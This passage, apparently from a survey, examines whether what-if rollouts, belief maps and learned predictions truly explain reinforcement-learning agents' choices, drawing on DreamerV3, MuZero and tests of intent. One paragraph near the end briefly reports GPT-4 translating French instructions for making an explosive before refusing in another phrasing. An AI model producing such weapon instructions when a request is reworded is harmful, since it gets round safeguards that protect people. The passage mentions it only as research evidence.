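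A simulator can also contain information the agent lacks. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, ghosts are edible for a while and then become dangerous again. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that an agent which sees only a few recent frames can't predict when this will happen, but the simulator tracks it. A what-if rollout might show Ms. Pacman chasing a ghost and dying when it becomes dangerous again. The danger would be real, but if the agent stayed away from the ghost, the reason could not be that it foresaw that moment.

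A separately trained model, such as the one van der Waa and colleagues' grid method may need, doesn't affect the agent's choice either. Its mistakes may also differ from the agent's. If the agent avoids a bridge because it fell off several times early in training, but the model learned from later, luckier runs, the rollout will show a safe crossing and the agent's detour will look pointless.

Training the explanatory model alongside the agent doesn't change this. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse world model to an agent that already has an ordinary one. The reverse model learns from the same recorded experience but is used only to produce explanations.

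### How DreamerV3 uses its world model

The agent in that work is a version of DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. DreamerV3 learns its policy from rollouts that its world model generates. Its state consists of a running memory h and a compact code z for the current observation x.

| Part | What it computes | Needed to pick an action? |
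|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | the new h, from the previous h, z and action | yes |
| Encoder | z, from h and the observation x | yes |
| Dynamics predictor | a guess at z, from h alone | no |
| Reward predictor | the reward, from h and z | no |
| Continue predictor | whether the run goes on, from h and z | no |
| Decoder | an image, from h and z | no |
| Critic | the expected return, from h and z | no |
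| Actor | a probability for each action, from h and z | yes |

The world model learns from recorded experience. The decoder learns to reproduce the real image, and the dynamics predictor learns to match the code that the encoder produces when given that image. A weaker term in the training objective also pushes the encoder towards codes that are easy to predict.

The actor and critic then learn from imagined experience, as follows:

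1. The computer takes a state (h, z) from a recorded run.
2. The actor picks an action.
3. The sequence model updates h, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next z without an image.
4. The reward and continue predictors estimate the reward and whether the run has ended.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to a horizon of 16.

The decoder takes no part in this loop, so nobody needs to generate a picture at any point.

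During training, such imagined rollouts cause changes in the agent's later behaviour. For example, a half-trained actor at the start of the three-by-three grid might go right two-thirds of the time and up otherwise. If it plays well from then on, an accurate critic's estimate of the expected return is ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 3. An imagined rollout that begins with "up" returns 1, which is 2 below that estimate, so the update makes "up" less likely. One that begins with "right" returns 4, which is 1 above it, so the update makes "right" more likely.

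At run time, the sequence model and encoder turn the new observation into h and z, and the actor samples an action from them "without lookahead planning", as the paper puts it. No rollout of "up" exists at that moment, so if a user asks about "up", someone has to feed that action into the world model, run it forward and decode the result. The rollout is more than an outsider's guess, because it comes from the model used to train the actor. But it didn't cause the action, because the actor chose without it.

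The rollout shown as an explanation also differs from the many rollouts the actor trained on, which started from other states and came from earlier versions of the world model. Much of what the actor learned also depended on rewards beyond the end of those 16-step rollouts, which the critic had to estimate. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, these later rewards carry about 95% of the total weight of future rewards (0.997¹⁶ ≈ 0.95).

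The actor may still use predictions indirectly, because it reads a state that the world model has shaped to carry information about the future. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image-reconstruction objective from shaping this state, performance suffered far more than when they stopped reward and value prediction from doing so. The state therefore probably contains much of what a decoded rollout shows. Finding out whether the actor uses that information would require experiments that alter the predictions and check whether the actions change.

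### Strong agents with weak world models

An agent can play well even if its world model gives inaccurate what-if rollouts. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained DreamerV3 and four other agents that learn from their own world models (DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM). They then froze the world models and let an outside policy, trained in the real game, choose the actions. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's model, and STORM's did not respond properly to the actions. The same models had produced consistent rollouts when the agents' own policies chose the actions.

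Lu and colleagues also trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21:

| Agent | Score of the original policy | Score of the policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

For each of the four agents also tested on 26 Atari games, the new policy did worse in at least 22. Each agent had only one training run, so the exact figures could change.

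A new policy is a harder test of the model than most explanations are, because it starts out playing badly and reaches situations that a skilled agent seldom meets. A what-if rollout usually contains one action the agent would not have chosen, after which the agent's own policy takes over, so its accuracy is probably between that of the consistent rollouts and that of the broken ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model may work mainly as a source of extra practice near the agent's current behaviour, while fresh experience keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the model partway through training and kept training the policy. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER showed a weaker effect and Simulus did not deteriorate, so the explanation is at best partial. If it holds for a given agent, the final model needs to be accurate only near the agent's current behaviour, and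 it may be inaccurate for a foil, which by definition departs from that behaviour.

### One step of decision-time planning

Hamrick and colleagues call DreamerV3's kind of learning background planning, because the model updates a policy. In decision-time planning, the model helps to select the action itself. A simple planner of this kind could work in the three-by-three grid by imagining two moves for each candidate and computing

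score = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² V(s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards, s₂ is the predicted state after two moves, and V is a learned estimate of the return from there. With γ = 0.5 and accurate predictions, the two candidates come out like this:

| Candidate | Predicted rewards | Predicted position | Learned value there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0, 0 | bottom right corner | 16 | 0.25 × 16 = 4 |
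| up, up | 0, 0 | top left corner | 4 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 |

The planner moves right, observes where it has arrived, and plans again.

Now suppose the model wrongly predicts a puddle in the cell to the right, with a reward of −5. The score for "right, right" falls to −5 + 4 = −1, so the agent goes up. A rollout that includes the puddle shows why the agent went up, even though the prediction is wrong. A rollout from the true simulator would correctly show a dry floor, but it wouldn't help explain the choice.

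The table also shows that such a rollout doesn't explain the value estimate at its end, which is a single number given without reasons, like a Q-value. Neither pair of moves earns any reward, so the whole difference of 3 points comes from these learned values. If V wrongly assigned 20 to the top left corner, "up, up" would score 5 and the agent would go up, although both imagined paths would look the same.

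PlaNet, an earlier system that introduced the type of world model DreamerV3 uses, scores action sequences by their predicted rewards alone. The score therefore depends entirely on the imagined steps and ignores anything after them. With a horizon of two moves, PlaNet would score both routes 0, so the scores would not favor either route.

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), a planner for tasks such as robot control, includes a learned value. It chooses each action by optimising short imagined trajectories in the latent space of a world model. The model has no decoder, so the trajectories remain codes that people cannot read.

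### Which futures MuZero's search considers

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which builds a tree of possible futures before every move. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and assigns a probability to each action. Each simulation follows the tree to an untried action, adds the resulting state and passes the estimated value back up the tree. The published system ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

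At each branch, the search takes the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n)

where Q(a) is the average result of trying a so far, P(a) is the probability that the policy network suggests, n is the number of times the search has tried a, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25. MuZero then picks its move according to how often the search tried each action.

The formula can keep the search from ever trying a foil. Suppose the policy network gives "right" probability 0.9 and "up" probability 0.1, and that Q runs from 0 to 1. After 49 simulations, the search has tried only "right", with an average result of 1, and counts the untried "up" as 0. "Right" scores 1 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 7/50 = 1.16, while "up" scores 1.25 × 0.1 × 7 = 0.88. The fiftieth simulation therefore also goes right, and the agent moves without having simulated "up". An explainer can still generate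 a rollout of "up" from the model, but that rollout played no part in the choice. It is better to take rollouts from the search tree and report how often the search visited each branch.

Even the branches that the search visited may not have affected the agent's choice. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero with search, then tested it without search, so that the policy network chose actions alone. Across eight tasks, the agents kept a median of 90.3% of their full strength. Search at test time was crucial in only a few, such as 9×9 Go and the Acrobot task. Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, and suggest that the policy network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. A trained MuZero agent therefore often depends less on search than one would expect from its design, which makes it more like DreamerV3.

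These are averages over whole games, but a user cares about one move. The agent already computes the top-ranked moves from both the policy network and the search, so comparing them takes almost no extra computation. If the moves differ, the imagined futures and their values changed the choice. If they agree, the search may only have confirmed the policy network's choice.

### What MuZero's model learns to predict

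MuZero's training objective sums the errors in its predicted rewards, values, and policy. It doesn't require the hidden state to match the real state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets this objective through value equivalence, the principle that a model only has to get the rewards and values right. If the floor of the grid were part grass and part stone, with no effect on movement or reward, a value-equivalent model could discard the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a model can produce accurate images and still be poor for control if it misses something that affects the reward.

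MuZero's model only partly achieves even this narrower aim. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the model's predicted total reward for a series of actions with the real total. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew over longer ones, even for the agent's own behaviour.

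He and colleagues then checked every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the cart). The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Like other learned models, it is therefore least accurate on foils. This also helps explain why MuZero plays well with such a model, since the policy network steers the search towards sequences the model predicts better. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the learned values with random play inside the model, planning failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout.

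The learned values are also less reliable for foils. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tries all actions equally, and performance collapsed even when they used the true simulator instead of the learned model. This rules out prediction errors as the cause. They suspect that the value estimates are often too far off for actions the policy rarely takes. A rollout can therefore be correct in every frame and still end in a state whose value estimate is badly wrong.

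### Pictures of a hidden state

Viewing a latent rollout requires a decoder, another network with its own errors. It can leave out details that are in the hidden state or add ones that aren't. In the grid with grass and stone, a decoder for the value-equivalent model would have to guess the floor. If it drew grass along the upper route, a viewer might conclude that the agent dislikes grass.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on 9×9 Go, the board game Gomoku and three Atari games. In Breakout, the decoded image of the current screen lacked the ball, even before the model had predicted anything. The agent still scored 359 on average, compared with 383 for a version without a decoder. It is hard to see how it could do so well without some information about the ball, so the hidden state probably contained some that the decoder failed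 to draw.

A decoder can easily omit small objects because leaving them out barely affects the average error. A ball of four pixels, for example, takes up less than 0.05% of the 96 × 96 image. Minimizing average error can also cause blur. If the hidden state doesn't determine which of four places a ghost is in, the image with the smallest average squared error shows a ghost at quarter strength in all four.

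The pictures got worse as Guei and colleagues ran the model further ahead. In the Atari games, they matched the real screens reasonably well for five steps, which is as far as MuZero looks ahead in training, and much less well after that. In the board games, they deteriorated less. In Gomoku, the search sometimes placed a stone on an occupied point or played on after one side had won, and the decoded boards became blurry. The predicted values still remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so the agent could get a sound value from a rollout that a viewer would dismiss as nonsense.

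A simple check is to decode the agent's state for the current screen and compare the decoded image with the real one. If the ball is already missing from the decoded image, its absence from a what-if rollout is uninformative.

The decoder's training also matters because it can change the agent. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, so their pictures come from a somewhat different agent than plain MuZero, whose hidden states aren't trained to reconstruct images. The version with a decoder did better at Ms. Pacman and slightly worse at Breakout and Pong, and Hamrick and colleagues found that a similar addition did not change MuZero's overall pattern of results. Training a decoder afterwards would leave the agent unchanged, but the decoder could recover only what the hidden states happen to contain.

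Lu and colleagues improved their pictures of Pong by penalizing errors around the ball. In DreamerV3's retrained model, the ball then stayed visible and bounced off the paddle. The method requires someone to know in advance which objects matter. Decoding is less of a problem for DIAMOND, because its policy learns directly from the images its world model generates.

### What each source can show

| Source of the rollout | What it can show | What it cannot show |
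|---|---|---|
| True simulator | What the foil leads to, including events the agent had no means of foreseeing | Whether the agent predicted any of those events |
| Model trained separately to explain | An estimate of what the foil leads to when no simulator is available | Whether the agent predicted the same, or whether the estimate is right |
| World model used only in training (DreamerV3) | What the model that trained the actor now predicts for the foil | What the actor relied on when it chose, or which imagined futures it learned from |
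| World model consulted at the moment of choice (PlaNet, TD-MPC2, MuZero) | Predictions that entered into the choice, if the planner evaluated that branch and the decoder is accurate | Why the learned value at the end is high or low, or whether the agent would have chosen the same action without planning |

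## What an agent without a world model can be said to expect

A model-free agent produces no rollouts to decode. In the three-by-three grid, its Q-value of 1 for "up" is consistent with two different futures. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) ask which future such an agent expected. They prove that its Q-values may not contain this information, and propose keeping a second record during training that does contain it.

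### Two routes with the same value

The proof uses a small decision chain in which the agent can take either of two routes, both worth 2. Call the routes A and B, and suppose that one unrewarded step leads to the fork between them. Without discounting, three different agents could have these values:

| What the agent does at the fork | Q of the first step | Q of route A | Q of route B |
|---|---|---|---|
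| Always takes A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always takes B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three agents are optimal. A method that receives only the Q-values must give the same answer for all three, so it will be wrong about at least two. Yau and colleagues conclude that no general post-hoc method can recover an agent's intended outcome in traditional reinforcement learning, and that someone has to collect the information while the agent trains.

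In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), one reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows only that recovery isn't always possible. The reviewer seems to be right. After a step right in the grid, only one shortest route remains, and anyone who knows the layout can trace it by following the highest Q-value from cell to cell. Exact ties are also rare when the Q-values are noisy estimates.

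Someone who has the agent's policy and a simulator can also break the ties. The policy determines which route the agent takes at the fork, and the simulator shows where that route leads. Some definitions of intention require little more than this. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) measures intention by how close a policy comes to the best policy for reaching a given outcome. If the agent's actions hardly affect whether the outcome occurs, the evidence is too weak to support a claim of intention.

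Yau and colleagues want something narrower: the future whose rewards went into the Q-value. A correct forecast of the agent's behavior can differ from that future. Suppose the agent took route A in nearly all its training runs, so the first step's Q-value of 2 came from rewards along A. A few late runs then raise the estimate for B to 2.01, and the agent switches. A simulation correctly shows the agent taking B, although the first step's value still comes almost entirely from rewards along A.

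### Recording visits alongside rewards

The remedy is a belief map, written H. For each action a in each state s, H(s, a) lists every state-action pair in the task and the discounted number of visits to it that the agent's experience predicts. The agent updates this map at the same moments as its Q-values:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1_{s,a} + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value there, and 1_{s,a} is a map with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. This is the Q-learning rule with the reward replaced by 1_{s,a}, which records the visit.

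For example, in a two-step chain with γ = 0.9, the first step might earn 0 and the second 10. The fully trained map for the first step then contains 1 visit to that step and 0.9 visits to the second. Multiplying each entry by the reward for its step and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is also the Q-value of the first step.

The two agree even before training has finished. With a learning rate of 0.5 and all tables starting at zero, the first two runs give these values:

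| After | Visits to the last step in the first step's map | Those visits × 10 | Q of the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 0.225 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Full training | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

In general, if R lists the reward for every state-action pair, then H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The equation holds at the start because both tables contain only zeros. If it holds before an update, multiplying the update rule for H by R turns 1_{s,a} into the reward and each map into its Q-value. The result is the update rule for Q, so the equation still holds afterwards.

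It matters that the Q-values and the map both start at zero. Designers sometimes start all Q-values high to encourage an agent to explore. If the Q-values started at 5 and the map at zero, those 5 points would not come from any visits, and the map would account for the Q-values only after training had removed the effect of those points. The argument also holds only if each state-action pair brings the same reward every time.

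Belief maps take a lot of memory. A task with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 Q-values, but a full set of maps has 3,000 × 3,000 entries, or 9 million. For larger tasks, neural networks can approximate both H and Q, but each network makes its own errors, so the guarantee no longer holds. One can still multiply the approximate map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value. A large gap shows that the map is missing something, but a close match does not prove that the map is correct, because in the chain with two routes, a map of A and a map of B both give 2.

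### When belief and simulation disagree

The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the single counterexample also asked what belief maps add to simulating the agent from the same state and recording where it goes. They add nothing for a fully trained table in an unchanged environment with no ties, because the map matches the average of many simulations. The maps become useful when the agent's experience poorly represented its environment.

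Yau and colleagues give an example from blackjack, in which a player draws cards to get close to 21 and loses by going over it. Their poorly trained agent stops drawing cards while its total is still low. The belief map shows that it does this because it overestimates its chance of going over 21.

For example, suppose an agent has drawn on 13 without an ace only four times and gone bust three times. Its value for drawing then reflects a risk of about 75%, and so does its belief map. The real risk is 38%, because 5 of the 13 ranks (nine, ten, jack, queen and king) make the hand go bust. A simulator that deals from the real odds shows the 38% risk, which makes the agent's decision to stick look like a strange preference. The belief map suggests too little training instead. More practice hands would probably fix that, whereas changing the reward would not address it.

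The results in two other tasks are harder to interpret. In cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the deep Q-network's maps were fuzzier than those from a table-based agent. The reviewer asked whether the maps showed anything beyond an agent behaving reasonably. In the taxi task, the maps mark the squares the taxi is due to visit, and comparing two maps shows where two future routes diverge. Yau and colleagues also reported a bias in their deep Q-network on this task, but the reviewer couldn't find it in the figure.

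The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) complained that the approach assumes a mismatch between the agent's picture of its environment and the real one, and asked for evidence that this happens in practice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an independent user study, contains one case. Participants watched an agent play a game in which it could damage friendly forts, and some described the agent as afraid of situations that might arise later. The researchers traced this "paranoia" to SARSA, the algorithm that trained the agent.

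SARSA updates a Q-value with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which during training is sometimes random. A path of four cells might run beside a trap with a 100-point penalty. If one move in ten is random and one random move in four leads into the trap, the agent falls in on about 10% of its training trips, and the path's value drops by nearly 10 points. A simulation run after training, without the random moves, shows the agent passing the trap safely every time, so a viewer would see no reason for it to avoid the path. A belief map that followed SARSA's updates would include the falls.

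The agent never uses the belief map H to select an action, so deleting H after training would not change its behaviour. For tabular agents, the map accurately describes how experience built up the Q-value, whereas a rollout from an outside simulator does not. But it is generous to say the agent "expects" what the map shows, since a Q-table contains only the total expected reward. A second NeurIPS reviewer wanted further evidence that the maps show intent, and suggested testing them on an agent whose intent is known beforehand or using them to change an agent's behaviour.

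### Building the prediction into the choice

One can also design an agent that has to use its predictions. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, calculate a Q-value in two stages. One network predicts how much of certain features, such as fuel use or safe landings, will follow an action. These predictions are discounted totals, like Q-values, but of features instead of rewards. A second network, the combining function, calculates the Q-value from these predictions alone, so the agent's preferences between actions depend only on the features it predicts will follow.

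Suppose a spacecraft's combining function is 10 × (chance of landing) − 2 × (fuel used):

| Action | Chance of landing | Fuel used | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main engine | 0.9 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Left engine | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 |

The main engine's Q-value is 3 points higher than the left engine's, because its better chance of landing adds 10 × 0.4 = 4 and its extra fuel subtracts 2 × 0.5 = 1. If someone lowered the predicted chance of landing with the main engine to 0.4, its Q-value would fall to 1 and the agent would fire the left engine instead, which no change to a belief map could make it do.

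The training procedure keeps each prediction tied to the feature it is named for. The prediction network learns only from what happens to the features, and it stays fixed when the combining function learns from rewards. If rewards could adjust both networks, the output labelled "fuel" might come to represent something else that improved the Q-value.

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its parts add up to the difference between the two Q-values. They point out that the method of van der Waa and colleagues fails this test because it simulates the policy afterwards, independently of the calculation behind the agent's preference. For long lists of features, they keep only the smallest set of favourable features that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. In the example, that leaves the chance of landing, since 4 is greater than 1.

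Soundness in this sense still leaves room for choice. When the combining function is not a simple weighted sum, Lin and colleagues calculate each feature's weight by averaging the function's slope along a straight line from the foil's predictions to the fact's. If the function multiplies two features and both rise from 0 to 1, this gives each feature half the credit. Another method could raise one feature first and then the other, and give all the credit to the one that rose last. The predictions are right and the total is correct under either method, but how the total is divided among the features is partly a convention.

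In cartpole and a lunar-landing task, these agents' final performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of standard deep Q-networks. In Tug of War, a two-player strategy game built in StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features eventually won nearly every game. Lin and colleagues also compared the predictions with simulations of every available action, including those the agent did not choose, and the errors were small by the end of training.

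The explanations also exposed faults in the agent. In cartpole, when the cart was near the right edge of the track, the agent pushed left, and the explanation attributed this to the edge. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the situation, the agent again pushed left, now towards the nearby edge, and the explanation attributed this to the angle of the pole. The agent had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was, probably because it had rarely been there. A simulation would have shown the cart leaving the track but not which prediction had outweighed the danger.

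In Tug of War, the agent played an opponent it had not trained against and lost a base in the bottom lane, although it had the money to defend it. The agent did predict a benefit from defending, but it predicted a larger one from attacking in the top lane. In training, it had never lost to an attack on the bottom lane like the one this opponent made.

These explanations depend on features that people choose in advance. If a designer leaves out noise, no explanation will include it, and using the reward as the only feature would reduce the explanation to the Q-value alone. Like the belief maps, the totals also omit the order of events. Lin and colleagues left user studies to later work, so their examples show what an expert can find with these explanations but not whether other people would find it.

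### Whether general agents must contain a world model

In the cases so far, a model-free agent has predictions only if someone adds them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent has them even if no one added them. Their agent takes a goal as input, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". If it does well at enough goals of this kind, its policy contains the information needed to predict its environment, however the agent was designed.

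Their proof extracts this information by offering the agent bets. Suppose that "up" slips with an unknown probability in some cell of the grid. One gives the agent a choice of two goals, which it makes with its first move:

- go left first, and then slip at most r times in ten tries of "up" from that cell
- go right first, and then slip more than r times in those ten tries

An agent that knows the true slip chance is 0.3 goes right when r is 2, because the probability of more than two slips is 62%. It goes left when r is 3, because the probability of at most three slips is 65%. Anyone who sees it switch between 2 and 3 can infer that the slip chance is between about 0.26 and 0.36. Repeating this for every state and action yields a complete transition function.

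Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. The agent must reach each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If it does so for all goals with up to n successive parts, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a slip chance of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error bound is 0.23 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Agents that can carry out longer sequences of goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Those that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal one can have a policy that reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

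A test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low. The average error also fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't act at random. For example, one can ask the agent to bet on either one slip or a run of safe steps. With a slip chance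 of 0.3, three safe steps (34%) are more likely than one slip, but four (24%) are less likely. The agent's two answers place the slip chance between 0.28 and 0.32.

### Encoded in the policy or used in the choice

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, an essay on a related conjecture, treats an internal world model as a feature of a system's structure rather than its behaviour. A theorem about policies concerns behaviour, and very different structures can produce the same behaviour.

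The bets in Cifuentes's proof have no time limit, so after the first move an agent can pursue them optimally by moving at random until it has tried "up" often enough. An agent could therefore consist of eleven stored answers, one for each r from 0 to 10, and a rule to move at random afterwards. It would handle every bet about that cell perfectly, and anyone could read the slip chance off its answers, yet no part of it would predict where a step leads. An agent that handled all possible goals could hardly work this way, because their number grows very quickly with n. But a list is enough for the proof, which uses only a small set of goals.

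Cifuentes acknowledges two further difficulties with his theorem. First, it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know its environment at all. Second, if slower success counted for less, random wandering would no longer be optimal and the theorem might be false. This is a serious restriction, because most reinforcement-learning agents discount later rewards.

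The recovered model also describes something somewhat different from the belief map. It approximates the real environment, because the agent's success ties its choices to the real odds, whereas the blackjack agent is interesting because its odds are wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure returns an agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what a sceptic would want proved.

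Even a successful extraction may miss the events that matter most in a what-if rollout. Suppose a floor gives way once in a hundred steps. With n = 101 and a failure rate of 0.2, the permitted error is 0.016, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of the floor giving way. The recovered model could therefore leave out the danger, and a rollout based on it would show a safe crossing.

Most of the agents in the preceding sections cannot take such bets. The highway agents that COViz explains and the taxi each have one fixed reward and no input for a goal, so nobody can offer them a choice between slipping and not slipping, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. They may still predict the consequences of their actions. Researchers who probed the inner layers of some model-free networks have reported signs of planning, but that evidence comes from those networks' activations rather than from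 a general proof about what capable agents must contain.

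## Tests of whether a rollout shows the agent's reasons

Researchers who find a forecast inside a network, or simulate one separately, still have to show that the forecast affects what the agent does. People have often skipped this step when using saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Of these claims, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

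Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible accounts of this kind. In Breakout, a popular account is that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlight did not reliably move with them. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score made the agent play worse to varying degrees but hardly changed the maps. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies near the player more than distant ones, but measurements showed no such pattern, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

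A what-if rollout is probably even more persuasive than a heat map, because it shows events instead of coloured patches. It needs the same kind of test, and researchers must first define "reason" in a way that an experiment can check.

### What counts as a reason

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test of whether an agent intends an outcome. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want the fire if he could have the money without it, so he intends to get the money. He would want the fire just as much if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect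 that he foresees but does not intend.

The same reasoning applies to the three-by-three grid, where "right" is worth 4 and "up" is worth 1. If the cell to the right of the start has a bell that rings when the agent enters but brings no reward, a what-if rollout of "up" differs from the agent's own route in two ways: the bell does not ring, and the agent arrives two moves later.

| Outcome guaranteed after "up" | Value of "up" | As good as "right"? |
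|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No |
| The bell rings | 1 | No |
| The agent reaches the exit on its third move | 4 | Yes |

The agent therefore intends the early arrival but not the ringing, even if it predicts both perfectly. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also raise "up" to 4, but the definition admits only the smallest sufficient set of outcomes, and the ringing isn't needed.

Sets of outcomes matter because an agent can have several reasons. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so giving is worth 3 overall. If one benefit is guaranteed whether or not she gives, keeping the money is worth 2, so she still gives. If any two are guaranteed, keeping it is worth 4, so she doesn't give. Two is therefore the smallest number of guaranteed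 benefits that changes her choice, and each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. An experimenter who removed one benefit at a time would see her donate anyway and might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

All these values come from the agent's world model, so even a puddle that exists only in that model can be one of the agent's reasons.

That picture is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which researchers guarantee the outcome in the environment and see whether the agent changes its policy. In the video game CoinRun, an agent had learned to run to the end of each level, where the coin had always been. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The two versions provably agree if the agent responds optimally to every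 change in the environment and chooses its policy over the alternative only when it does strictly better, but few trained agents meet that condition.

Changing the environment can also affect more than the outcome being tested. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural version implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or led GPT-4 to put being harmless ahead of being helpful.

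Neither version requires the agent to simulate anything. A model-free agent whose Q-values respond to the length of each route may intend to arrive early without predicting the cells along the way. To show that a particular forecast influenced the choice, researchers have to intervene on the forecast itself.

### Altering the prediction but not the world

The altered-prediction test does this. The experimenter records the agent's state, its predictions and its action, then changes one predicted outcome and lets the agent choose again from the same real state. Repeating this for N decisions gives the share of actions that change:

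F = (number of decisions in which action(s, altered p) ≠ action(s, p)) / N

where s is the state and p the prediction. If the agent chooses partly at random, it must use the same random numbers both times.

In the grid, a planner that compares scores of 4 and 1 keeps going right if someone subtracts 2 from the predicted reward for "right", and goes up if someone subtracts 5. Now imagine 100 decisions in which the planner's best action leads the second-best by less than 2 points in 55 cases and by less than 5 points in 90. Beside it stands a model-free agent with a separately trained explainer, whose forecasts are much better than the planner's:

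| | Correct forecasts | Actions changed by a 2-point penalty | Actions changed by a 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a mediocre world model | 70% | 55 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Model-free agent with a separate explainer | 99% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The explainer always scores zero because the agent's action depends only on s. Changing p cannot affect the action, so better forecasts would not raise the score. The planner's score depends on the size of the penalty, so a single value of F is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports how large the alterations were.

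It also matters which action the agent switches to. A corrupted prediction may simply disrupt the network, so that the agent acts differently without having responded to the prediction's content. Atrey and colleagues warn of a related problem with saliency methods, which blur or mask pixels and so produce images that could never appear in the game. A careful test therefore counts only switches to the action that the altered prediction favours, and compares them with the effect of random alterations of the same size. It should also alter details that ought to make no difference, such as the bell.

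An agent can score low even if it uses its predictions. Like Alice, it may have other reasons that would lead it to the same choice without the altered one, or its policy network may recommend the same move as the search.

### Robots that imagine video

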